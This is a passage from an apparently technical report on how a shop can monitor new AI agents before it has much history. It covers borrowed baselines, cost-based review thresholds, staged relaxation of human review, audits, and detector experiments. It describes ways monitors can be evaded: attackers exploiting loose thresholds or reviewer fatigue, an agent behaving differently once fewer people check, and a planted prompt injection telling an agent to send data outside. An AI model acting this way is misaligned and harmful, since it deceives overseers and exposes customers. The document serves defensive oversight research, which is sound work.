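Once the agent has some runs, the shop can check how closely its behaviour matches that of the agents whose baseline it borrowed. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tried this on social-media accounts used in influence campaigns. It fitted a model of each group's behaviour and measured how differently two such models act in the same situations. Across 18 pairs of training and test groups, detectors tended to do worse when the groups' behaviour differed more (rank correlation −0.58). Detectors trained on two Russian groups reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) of only 0.55 and 0.59 on Chinese accounts.

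Some of the 18 pairs share a group, so they are not independent tests, and the data come from social-media accounts rather than AI agents. The distance is attractive for a cold start because an operator could compute it from ordinary runs, without labelled attacks, and use it to decide which borrowed detectors to test first.

A wrong match can set the threshold too high or too low. Suppose the shop adds an agent that answers questions about order status and sends an email in one run out of five. It uses the same model and tools as the refund agents, so the shop puts it in their group and gives it a threshold of 11.4 write calls. An attacker could then make it send ten emails in a run without triggering an alarm. The same threshold is too low for the recall agent. It would flag 28% of that agent's good runs, and staff might start closing its alerts unread. If the whole group shares an unsafe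 behaviour, the new agent's baseline will include it too.

The agent's own runs gradually correct a wrong group mean. After n runs, the share of the error that remains is (s²/t²) / (n + s²/t²). When s²/t² is 4, half of the error is gone after 4 runs and nine-tenths after 36. If the older agents were so alike that t² was only 0.4, s²/t² would be 40, and the same corrections would take 40 and 360 runs. A very uniform group therefore saves the most time if the new agent belongs in it, but the error takes longest to correct if the agent doesn't.

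The monitor also needs to correct the borrowed standard deviation. If it learned the order-status agent's true average but kept the standard deviation of 4, its threshold would still be nearly 7 write calls, even though the agent hardly ever makes one.

### Adjusting for a known difference

Sometimes the shop knows how the new agent's work will differ. Suppose an older agent has 100 reference runs, of which 80 are refunds and 20 are delivery queries, and the new agent will handle 30% refunds and 70% delivery queries. *Importance weighting* counts each old run according to

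weight = share of its kind in the new work / share of its kind in the old work.

A refund gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a delivery query gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If refunds average 5 write calls and delivery queries average 1, the baseline falls from 4.2 to 2.2 write calls. The method corrects for the different mix of work, but it assumes that both agents handle the same kind of request in the same way.

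Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 100 old runs have an effective sample size of 39. If only one of them had been a delivery query, it would get a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about two.

The same weights can go into the conformal p-value from the previous section. The monitor adds up weights instead of counting runs, and the new run's own weight replaces the 1 in the numerator and the denominator. For a delivery query, the smallest possible p-value is 3.5/103.5, or 3.4%, so a monitor with a 1% target could never flag a delivery query. With 100 unweighted runs it could, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, just under 1%.

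The method fails for a tool that no agent has used before. The tool's share of the old work is zero, so calculating the weight means dividing by zero, and there is no old run to count more heavily. If a tool is very rare in the old runs, a new run that uses it gets a very large weight and its p-value approaches 1. A monitor that treated a new tool as the limit of this case would never flag a run that used one, however strange the run was.

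The shop can get a little further by describing tools by what they do. It has no history for a tool that changes delivery addresses, but it may have hundreds of runs in which agents edited a customer's record. Schein and colleagues similarly had cast lists for films nobody had rated. This approach assumes that agents will use the new tool as they used the old ones. It also treats all edits alike, even though an attacker has much more to gain from redirecting a parcel than from correcting a misspelled name.

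## Theory: strict thresholds in early deployment and when to relax them

A monitor's strictness should depend on how many runs the shop has seen and on how much the possible mistakes would cost, because some cost the shop far more than others.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a run is bad, c the cost of reviewing it, and L the loss that the review would prevent. A review is worth its cost when p × L is greater than c, so the shop should review a run when

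p > c / L.

If a review takes £5 of staff time and prevents a loss of £5,000, the threshold is 0.1%. L includes only the loss that the review prevents, so if reviewers recognise 80% of bad runs, L falls to £4,000 and the threshold rises to 0.125%. If they read the trace a day after the money has left, they can't prevent that loss, though they may prevent later ones.

A monitor produces anomaly scores, and Bayes' rule turns them into probabilities. With π again the share of all runs that are bad, a run with a given score has

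odds of being bad = π / (1 − π) × (frequency of that score among bad runs / frequency among good runs).

Nobody knows π for a new agent, so a cautious operator can use the highest value still consistent with the runs reviewed so far.

Suppose staff review n runs and find nothing wrong in any of them. Setting (1 − π)ⁿ to 5%, as in the calculation of the 59 reference runs, gives a 95% upper bound on π of about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

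The table puts the bound into Bayes' rule, with a review threshold of 0.1%.

| Clean reviewed runs | Upper bound on π | Review a run if its score is more than this many times as common among bad runs as among good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1/31 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1/3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 100 clean runs, the shop can skip a run only if its score is at least 31 times as common among good runs as among bad ones. Few runs will have such a score, so staff will read almost all of them. After 30,000 clean runs, they can skip even mildly suspicious ones. The shop can use staged attacks to estimate how common each score is among bad runs, as it did to estimate recall.

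Uncertainty about a new agent's normal behaviour is a reason to raise the threshold, but uncertainty about how often its runs are bad is a reason to lower it. The second effect is larger when a bad run costs a thousand times as much as a review.

An operator who only wants the lowest expected cost would use the average estimate of π instead of an upper bound. If every value of π was equally plausible at the start, that estimate is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, and it reaches 0.1% after 998 runs instead of 3,000. Using the upper bound requires about 2,000 extra reviews, which cost the shop £10,000 but protect it if the early runs were clean only by luck.

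### Checking more than once

Factories have long relaxed inspection in steps. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Harold Dodge's plan for production lines. An inspector examines every item until a fixed number in a row have no defects, then examines only a random fraction, and returns to examining every item after finding a defect.

Dodge's plan limits the average defect rate of what leaves the factory, but a clean streak is weaker evidence about the process itself. If 1% of an agent's runs are bad, it has a 5% chance of starting with 299 clean runs. If the count restarts after every bad run, the agent will eventually produce such a streak, on average after about 1,900 runs.

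Even when a team keeps the full record, checking it repeatedly raises the chance that an agent passes when it shouldn't. The usual 95% upper bound on the rate of bad runs falls below 1% after 299 runs with no bad ones, 473 with one, or 628 with two. If a team checks at all three points, an agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 9% chance of passing, and further checks raise that chance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with monitoring when outcomes arrive late, treats this as a multiple-testing problem.

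*Alpha spending* fixes the total chance of error, δ, in advance and divides it among the checks, so the chance of at least one wrong pass can't exceed δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of neural networks, gives the k-th check about 0.61 × δ/k², which adds up to δ even if the checks never end. With δ = 5%, the rule of three's usual bound of 3/n becomes 3.5/n at the first check, 4.9/n at the second and 5.7/n at the third.

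A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated confidence, so the operator can look after every run and stop whenever it likes. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds this margin to the observed failure rate:

√( log(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) ).

This formula suits common failures. With δ = 5%, an agent would need about 32,300 runs without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%, because the margin allows for as much random variation as in a coin toss.

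A sequential likelihood ratio works much better for rare failures. To test whether fewer than 1% of runs are bad, the shop starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each clean run and by 0.1 after each bad one. Each factor is the probability of that outcome if 0.1% of runs are bad, divided by its probability if 1% are. If the true rate is 1% or more, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. An agent with no bad runs reaches 20 after 332 runs. That is 33 more reviews than the fixed check at 299 needs, but the shop can check the number as often as it wants. Each bad run adds about 254 clean runs to the requirement.

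### One possible schedule

The schedule below uses the shop's costs and allows a 5% chance of relaxing too early, split evenly between its two relaxations. It assumes that the monitor flags 10% of runs and catches at least 95% of bad ones. Catching all of 59 staged attacks would support the 95% figure.

| Stage | What staff review | When to move on | Time at 100 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every run, before its actions take effect | 408 clean runs, plus 254 for each bad one | 4 days |
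| Flags and audits | Every flagged run and a random half of the others | 8,200 runs with no bad one found, plus 5,100 for each bad one | 12 weeks |
| Audits only | A random 5% of runs that could lose at most £500; other runs as before | – | – |

When full review ends, at most 1% of runs are bad and the monitor misses at most 5% of them, so at most about 0.06% of unflagged runs are bad. This is below the 0.1% threshold. Reading an unflagged run costs £5 and prevents at most £2.80 of expected loss, so the rest of the money pays for information about what the monitor misses.

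In the flags-and-audits stage, staff have at least a 50% chance of reading any given bad run, so each run provides only half as much evidence as it would if staff read them all. Auditing 10% of unflagged runs would save money each day but lengthen the stage to 41,000 runs. By the end of the stage, at most 0.1% of runs are bad. Even if the flagged tenth includes all the bad runs, only about 1% of flagged runs are bad, so a £5 review is worthwhile only if a bad run could cause a loss of more than £500.

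A shop with ten runs a day would need six weeks of full review and more than two years of flags and audits. A busy shop would move too quickly, because four days may not include a product recall or a month-end. It should also set a minimum period and, again, count customers rather than runs.

The shop also needs a rule for returning an agent to full review. It could do so after any run that would have caused a large loss, and withdraw an agent that never gets out of full review. The industrial *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* has instructions for a production line that spends too long under full inspection.

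### Runs that nobody reads

Once the shop's staff stop reading every run, reviewers still learn how many flagged runs were false alarms, but they don't see what the monitor missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how misleading this gap can be, using job postings labelled by AI. The labels were about 95% precise, yet an estimate based on them was nearly 40% too low, mostly because of postings the AI had failed to flag.

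Random audits correct the estimate if the shop records each run's chance of being audited and weights the results accordingly. A bad run found in a 10% audit counts as ten. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and staff read them all and find 8 bad ones. They also audit a random 90 of the other 900 and find one. A simple count would give the monitor credit for catching 8 of 9 bad runs, or 89%, but the weighted count is 8 of 18, or 44%. Because the audit found only one bad run, the true recall could still be anywhere from about 13% to 89%. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for checking the quality of online content that uses the same weighting in production to estimate how many bad items it lets through.

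The chance of an audit can vary from run to run. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives confidence sequences that stay valid when this chance depends on a run's score and on earlier results, provided that it is known and never zero. The bounds widen as the smallest chance shrinks. A shop could audit large refunds more often than order queries, but it can't exempt order queries and still estimate how many of them go wrong.

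Blocked runs are harder to learn from than completed ones. If the monitor stops a refund to an unfamiliar bank account, the shop doesn't find out whether the customer had changed banks. Staff can ask the customer, or let the agent finish in a test copy of the shop's systems. An operator can also collect this evidence before it starts blocking runs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) assigns thresholds at random to pilot tasks and has experts evaluate the answers that each threshold would release. It then picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among released answers below a limit, with a chosen level of confidence.

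### Reviewers, disasters and changed behaviour

The calculations so far treat every review as equally good. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a language model that scored the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. When missing the worst actions was counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 1,000 times for the shop, the policy with the lowest total loss sent almost everything to a human.

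Turan then simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 reviews and gets steadily worse after that. The reviewer missed 57% of dangerous actions when every action was reviewed, but 42% of dangerous actions got through when only 64% of actions were reviewed. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, and never under one that escalated 26%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the best review rate for real staff could be quite different.

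If the shop can't keep up with reviews, it shouldn't count unread runs as clean. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. It also recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If staff catch only half of the planted errors, the rule of three gives a bound of 6/n after n clean runs instead of 3/n.

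The schedule also becomes impractical when the possible loss is very large. If a bad run could cost £5 million, the threshold is one in a million, and the shop would need 3 million clean runs to reach it, which would take 82 years at 100 runs a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that some actions can never qualify for less oversight on their local record and should always require human approval. For the shop, exporting the whole customer database is probably one of these actions.

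The most serious objection is that an agent may behave differently once fewer people are checking. The model might recognise the change, or an attacker might wait for it. Clean runs under full review would then be weak evidence about later ones. Suppose the shop relaxes to a random 10% audit, every run from then on is bad, and the monitor flags none of them. On average, nine bad runs will go unread before an audit finds one, at a cost of £45,000.

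Random audits still limit this kind of damage. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that Dodge's plan limits the share of defects even when production is unstable, although the limit differs from Dodge's own. If the shop goes back to full review for 299 clean runs after every bad run it finds, unread bad runs can't exceed about 3% of the total over the long term. The limit holds only if neither the agent nor the attacker can predict which runs staff will audit. Random auditing also offers little protection against a single, very profitable bad run, which has a 90% chance of escaping the audit.

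### When to start again

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a change of model, prompt or harness as a reason to reassess the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends this to changes in memory, tools and the working environment. It also tracks which evidence depends on which component, so that a change affects only the permissions that relied on evidence about the changed component.

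For the shop, a new model version or a major change to the agent's instructions or memory should restart the whole schedule, because it can affect every run. A new tool should restart the schedule for runs that use it, and the shop should do extra audits of other runs in case the agent starts handling old requests differently. If the agent gets wider permissions, the shop should first recalculate L. If the refund limit rises from £500 to £5,000, the review threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent's old record may no longer be long enough even if its behaviour stays the same. Removing a permission shouldn't normally require a restart.

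Frequent updates could keep an agent under strict review indefinitely. The flags-and-audits stage takes 12 weeks at 100 runs a day, so an agent whose model changes every two months would never complete it. The shop could give the old version's record some weight, as it did when borrowing from similar agents, but it would have to guess how similar the two versions are. It could also keep using the old version until the new one has enough of a record, if the provider allows that.

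### Staged autonomy in practice

Several proposals from 2026 have agents gain independence in steps, but none of them tests whether relaxing thresholds on a statistical schedule keeps harm within the promised limit. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives unusually explicit rules. An agent starts by observing, then drafts work that a human reviews in full. It earns promotion separately for each skill. After the first step, promotion requires human approval and a correction rate that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. As written, this rule would block an agent that never needed correcting, since its rate can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja also warn that few corrections may mean reviewers have stopped checking. Their pilot measured the quality of answers to 40–60 prompts per condition and didn't test the promotion rules.

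Other designs do not settle how much evidence a promotion requires. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, proposes promoting a skill after reliable behaviour over "multiple invocations" and demoting it after one safety violation. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) lets only humans raise a skill's trust level and describes it as an open question how outcomes should otherwise change that level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a practitioner's suggestion to promote an agent once humans approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure.

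Experiments have concentrated on taking authority away. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1 that rises slowly after normal outcomes and drops by 30% after an anomaly. At the default settings, an agent loses permission to write data after two anomalies in a row and all its permissions after three. An agent needs 79 normal outcomes to recover from one anomaly. Across 23 settings, the system isolated agents after 1 to 10 anomalies. However, the design is lenient when the operator knows least about an agent, because a new agent starts at 0.8, with permission to write data.

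*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human review an agent needs, but not how to reduce that review over time. Its method chooses the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then checks the policy on new cases. On 750 clinical-audit cases, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The amount of review an agent needs therefore depends on how well its mistakes can be spotted as well as how many it makes.

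Utah has a staged review schedule for Doctronic's AI agent, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead reported 250 renewals per medication category, followed by a 10% check. If the total is 250 and all are error-free, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate across all the drugs combined, but there would be little more than one renewal per drug on average.

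About three months into the prescription refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended over the first five months. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor had to approve every renewal, so it had not yet tested what happens without that approval.

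## Experiments with very small baselines

Naagarajan and Streif found that a baseline built from three runs could separate failed runs from successful ones fairly well. This is compatible with an operator needing 59 good runs to be 95% confident that a monitor will flag at most 5% of good runs, because a monitor can rank runs roughly by how suspicious they are with far fewer baseline runs than it takes to estimate how many good runs will exceed a given threshold.

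### Silent failures in simulated customer service

Naagarajan and Streif used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to read and change a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run succeeds if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent has given the customer all the information the task requires.

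Most of the silent failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up. In one airline run, it looked up the customer's details and transferred the conversation to a human without changing the reservation. In other failures, the agent took a wrong action, such as trying to exchange items using an invented order number, #W0000000. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found only 66 with a step that made the goal impossible to achieve.

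Naagarajan and Streif collected two sets of runs by Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller set has one run for each of the 165 tasks, and 21 of these runs succeeded. The larger has four runs per task, 660 in all, and 64 succeeded. The successful runs served as the reference set, so even a small baseline took many runs to collect. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in only 3 of 55 extra airline runs, and they estimate that it would need roughly a thousand runs to produce 64 successes.

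The activation detector uses 4,096 numbers recorded at each step, all from the model's last layer. The text detector turns the agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then measures how far that list is from the average for successful runs. A third signal records whether any tool returned an error. The combined monitor puts the three on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. Adjusting the weights with labelled failures raised AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862.

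### Ranking with fewer runs

Naagarajan and Streif drew random subsets of the 21 successful runs, rebuilt the baseline from each subset, and averaged the results of 50 draws per size. The activation detector's AUROC was 0.842 with all 21 runs, stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 down to 5 runs, and was 0.803 with 3. The text detector's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.776. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the activation detector improved only from 0.678 with 3 runs to 0.702 with 50. *ICAD-LLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an anomaly detector used on several other kinds of data. That detector improved more slowly beyond five reference samples, but it had already been trained on other data sets.

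The τ-bench figures are too favourable because the test scores successful runs against a reference set of normal behaviour that includes them. With 21 reference runs, the set includes every success in the test. Naagarajan and Streif also ran a *leave-one-out* test, which removes each successful run from the reference set before scoring it. On the same 165 runs, this lowered the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.781 for activations and from 0.857 to 0.805 for text.

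The bias should be smaller with fewer reference runs. With only 3, 18 of the 21 successes are new to the monitor. If the test counted all 21 successes, and the 3 reference runs scored below every failure, an AUROC of 0.803 would imply an AUROC of about 0.77 for the 18 new ones. This is close to the leave-one-out figure of 0.781, so the ranking may depend even less on the number of reference runs than the published results suggest.

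The results on retail tasks, where only 5 runs succeeded, are less encouraging. The activation detector had an AUROC of 0.715 when the reference set included the runs it was scoring, but 0.473 in the leave-one-out test, slightly worse than guessing. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, but the good overall result could come mainly from the 16 airline successes. The detector was also less reliable when there were few outward signs of trouble, with an AUROC of 0.624 for failures in which no tool had returned an error.

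### Why a good ranking can come with a bad threshold

Suppose the shop's monitor scores each run by how many standard deviations its number of tool calls is from the average. If the first three runs happen to be very similar, the estimated standard deviation will be too small, and every new run will get too high a score. The monitor divides every distance by the same number, so the ranking of the runs and the AUROC stay the same, but more good runs exceed the threshold.

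If the counts are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations in either direction should flag 10% of good runs. A monitor that estimates the average and standard deviation from 3 runs will flag 29% on average. With 21 runs, it will flag about 12%. A detector that uses thousands of activations has a separate standard deviation for each, so errors in these estimates can also change how it ranks the runs, but many of the errors will average out.

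The size test measured only AUROC, so it can't show whether a threshold would keep its false-positive rate. In a separate test with all 21 reference runs and a 10% limit, the activation detector caught 56% of failures. The reported precision implies that it flagged 2 of the 21 successful runs. This is within the limit, but only because the threshold was set using the same 21 runs.

If the 21 scores had come from runs held back from the baseline, a threshold at the third-highest score would flag 13.6% of new good runs on average, and one deployment in twenty would flag more than 27%. The actual rate is probably higher, because the leave-one-out results suggest that new good runs score higher than the runs that defined the baseline.

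A direct test would draw many small reference sets, compute a baseline and a threshold from each, and count how many of the remaining good runs exceed the threshold. The 21 τ-bench successes are too few for this, but Qwen2.5-7B's 852 correct runs on GSM8K would be enough.

During a cold start, the shop can use the ranking without a threshold. If staff have time to read ten runs a day, they can read the ten with the highest scores. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend using their monitor to rank runs for review. A monitor that blocks runs automatically needs a threshold, so a high AUROC from a handful of runs isn't enough to justify automatic blocking.

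### Patterns learned from 60 inputs

Some monitors turn past runs into rules instead of scores. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns such rules during a *staging phase*, a trial period in which users give the agent only legitimate tasks. The rules cover the order in which the agent may call its tools, limits on numerical values such as input length or time of day, and patterns for the text it may pass to each tool. To write a text pattern, the system groups similar inputs, finds their shared beginnings and endings, and uses a language model to merge the results.

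The experiments covered a research assistant that summarises files and an IT support agent. Each application had 60 good inputs for staging, and another 40 good inputs and 10 violating ones for testing. In total, the system missed 2 of 20 violations and rejected 8 of 80 good inputs, so both error rates were 10%. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 1% to 32% for missed violations and from about 4% to 19% for rejected good inputs.

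Half of the wrongly rejected runs had unusually long inputs or took unusually long to process. The others followed legitimate workflows that had not come up during staging. In six more runs with good inputs, the system flagged a mistake by the agent's model, such as an invented file name. Abaev and colleagues reasonably count these six separately, but staff would have seen 14 alarms from 80 harmless requests.

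With only 10 staging inputs, the pattern for the file-writing tool accepted practically any text. Abaev and colleagues had considered testing policies built from smaller samples on the remaining inputs, but found this impractical because the patterns matched everything.

The shop could have the same problem if it learned a pattern for email subject lines. "Your refund", "Order 5512 delayed" and "Sorry about the kettle" have almost nothing in common, so a single pattern that covers all three may match any subject line. With 60 subject lines, the monitor might find 20 that begin with "Your refund for order" and write a narrower pattern for that group. More data makes this kind of rule stricter because the monitor can find groups of similar examples and describe each group separately.

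Even a detailed pattern can be too permissive. Abaev and colleagues print one policy that is meant to limit a research agent to text files in two folders, but its pattern also accepts any path that has no spaces and ends in ".txt". An operator should therefore test learned patterns with inputs that the patterns ought to reject.

Small samples can make text rules too loose, but they can also make numerical limits too tight. If a policy allows only the hours between the earliest and latest staging runs, a new good run has an 18% chance (2/11) of falling outside those hours after 10 staging runs, and a 3% chance after 60. Abaev and colleagues allow values up to twice the learned limit for most numerical attributes, but not for the time of day.

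### Lists of seen paths

A monitor can also list the tool sequences it has seen and flag any others. With little data, this is too strict, because many legitimate sequences haven't occurred yet. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. It estimates the chance that the next run will have a new sequence as the share of past runs whose sequence occurred only once. If 4 of the shop's first 20 runs each had a sequence that no other run had, about 20% of its next good runs will also have a new sequence and trigger an alarm.

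*TraceAegis* reduces this problem by splitting runs into smaller units. One of its two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the accepted symptom words, asks a tool which departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. TraceAegis learns from past runs that these two steps are interchangeable and stores one unit for each department. Eighteen departments form 306 ordered pairs, but the monitor needs examples of only 18 units.

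TraceAegis then uses a language model to summarise when each unit is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. It flags a new run if the run contains a unit that has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, the language model checks whether the conditions for each one hold, so TraceAegis can also catch a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry.

The clinic agent and a second agent, which handles purchase requests, each had 1,300 good runs and 300 abnormal ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 abnormal clinic runs and 280 abnormal purchasing runs, with F1 scores of 0.965 and 0.932. (The paper's introduction swaps the two scores.) Without the learned rules, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842.

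The reported rates imply that each test included 300 good runs, which would leave about 1,000 for learning the rules. Even with that much history, the monitor flagged about 10 good clinic runs and 21 good purchasing runs. Without the split into units, it flagged about 146 good clinic runs, which the paper attributes to rules that mixed visits to several departments. The full system flagged about 108 good clinic runs when its language model was Gemma-3-27B instead of DeepSeek-V3.

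TraceAegis also did well at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. But this agent normally follows five stages in a fixed order, and the clinic agent's workflow is also fixed, so neither test shows how well a list of paths would work for an agent that chooses its own steps. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so each new use requires new templates.

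A monitor can also treat an unseen sequence of actions as a reason for further checks. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and colleagues (2026) include a check that warns when the agent takes two actions in a row that never followed each other in good runs. They found that individual checks could make far too many errors, so their system combines several and sends unclear cases to further checks. It first looks for familiar values from trusted sources, such as a known email address, and then uses a language model to judge whether the action fits the user's request.

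Existing benchmarks have 5 to 15 handwritten tasks per agent, which Sequeira and colleagues considered too few to learn normal behaviour. They used a language model to generate 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings, which produced between 237 and 681 good runs for each of seven agents. The version of their monitor with handwritten checks still blocked 10.7% of good runs and sent 31% of its decisions to a language model. A version with a trained classifier reduced these figures to 3.6% and 3.1%, but it also needed examples of attacks to learn from.

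If the monitor only raises alarms, a rule that is too strict is usually safer for a new agent than one that is too loose. Staff see each false alarm and can add the path to the list after checking the run. A pattern that accepts everything produces no alarms, so nobody learns that it is failing. But if the monitor blocks runs, a strict list could stop much of the agent's legitimate work in its first weeks.

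### Simulated customers and small test sets

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench. GPT-4o, which also played the customers in Naagarajan and Streif's smaller set, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. 1% of its messages were short, against 29% for people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A monitor whose baseline comes from simulated conversations may therefore flag ordinary impatience or a missing order number as unusual.

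Changing the simulator can also change a detector's measured performance. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B as the simulator and kept the agent's settings the same, the text detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose slightly from 0.781 to 0.810. Neither result shows how the text detector would perform with real customers.

It is also unclear how many "successful" runs belong in the reference set. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 33% of the runs τ-bench scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the runs it scored as failures to be successful. The agent was GPT-5.2, so the shares could differ for Llama-3.1. A customer may also be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules. A simulated customer can distort a run without affecting its score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives leaking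 information and ending the conversation early as examples.

The larger τ-bench set contains four attempts at each task, and the leave-one-out test removes only the run being scored. Other successful attempts at the same task can stay in the reference set, so the test may be easier than monitoring an unfamiliar request.

The mix of good and bad runs is also unrealistic. In the smaller set, 87% of runs failed, which helped the detectors reach a precision of about 98% at the 10% limit. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that the combined monitor's precision would be 6% if 1% of runs failed. They also found that the activation detector's reference, built on one version of an agent, worked slightly less well after they changed how the agent chose its words.

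Tests with obvious violations can make a monitor look better than it is. AgentGuardian's examples include an email address with two @ signs and a research request for the year 2028. A real attacker would probably supply a valid address, and the policy would have to detect that it was the wrong one. The τ-bench failures involved no attacker, so they provide little evidence about whether a small baseline would detect a hijacked agent that completes its task and also sends customer data elsewhere.

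## Experiments on moving detectors to new tools, tasks and agents

A shop that can't wait for its new agent to build up a history can train a detector on labelled runs of other agents, including attacks, and use it from the first day. Abbasi and colleagues tested how well this works by training five detectors on one benchmark, then changing the tasks, the tools and finally the benchmark.

### The data and the detectors

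The training runs came from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote each run in one go, including the tools' outputs and a label for every step, so no agent carried out the tasks. Each domain has 20 to 23 tools, and no tool appears in more than one domain.

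In 5,536 of the runs, the agent obeys a planted instruction. In one, a customer asks about a loan, and the fee lookup returns a fake policy containing an instruction to send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then registers that address as a payment recipient. In 1,500 runs, the agent sees such an instruction and refuses it. Another 1,500 are *hard negatives*, harmless runs that look suspicious. In one of these, an email contains a request to forward a document to the company's own audit address. The other 4,000 are ordinary good runs.

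*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is more realistic because its agents actually call tools. They work through 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software, and a program usually checks the software's final state to see whether the attacker achieved their goal. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs of five models. The attack succeeded in 2,294 of these runs, and another 392 contained no attack.

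The five detectors use different inputs. The *behaviour detector* uses ten features that don't identify any tool, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. The *combined detector* adds the number of calls to each known tool. The *sequence detector* is a small neural network that takes the tool names in order, along with the same ten features. The *step detector* converts each step's tool name, arguments and output into numbers that represent their meaning. It follows the design of *DriftNet* (2026), whose developers have not released their code. The *text detector* uses only the words and word pairs that appear in a run.

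Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold at the score that flags 80% of the attacked training runs, and kept it there for the main tests. An operator with a new agent is in a similar position, because they have no labelled attacks on that agent to adjust the threshold with. Setting the threshold from attacked runs targets a chosen recall but doesn't control the false-positive rate, while setting it from benign runs controls the false-positive rate but not recall.

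### New tasks with familiar tools

The combined detector produced the results mentioned earlier, an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, on fresh AgentDrift runs with familiar tasks and tools. On the same runs, the sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936 and would have a precision of 24%, but it caught only 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%.

Precision also depends on the mix of good runs. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary good runs and 39% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every good run were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. For an agent that often gets unusual but legitimate requests, precision would be closer to the lower figure.

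Next, Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors on 35 tasks absent from the training data. The combined detector's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence detector's fell by 0.020, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so the training data had already included every tool used in these runs. A detector might work equally well if the shop asked its refund agent to handle exchanges with its existing tools.

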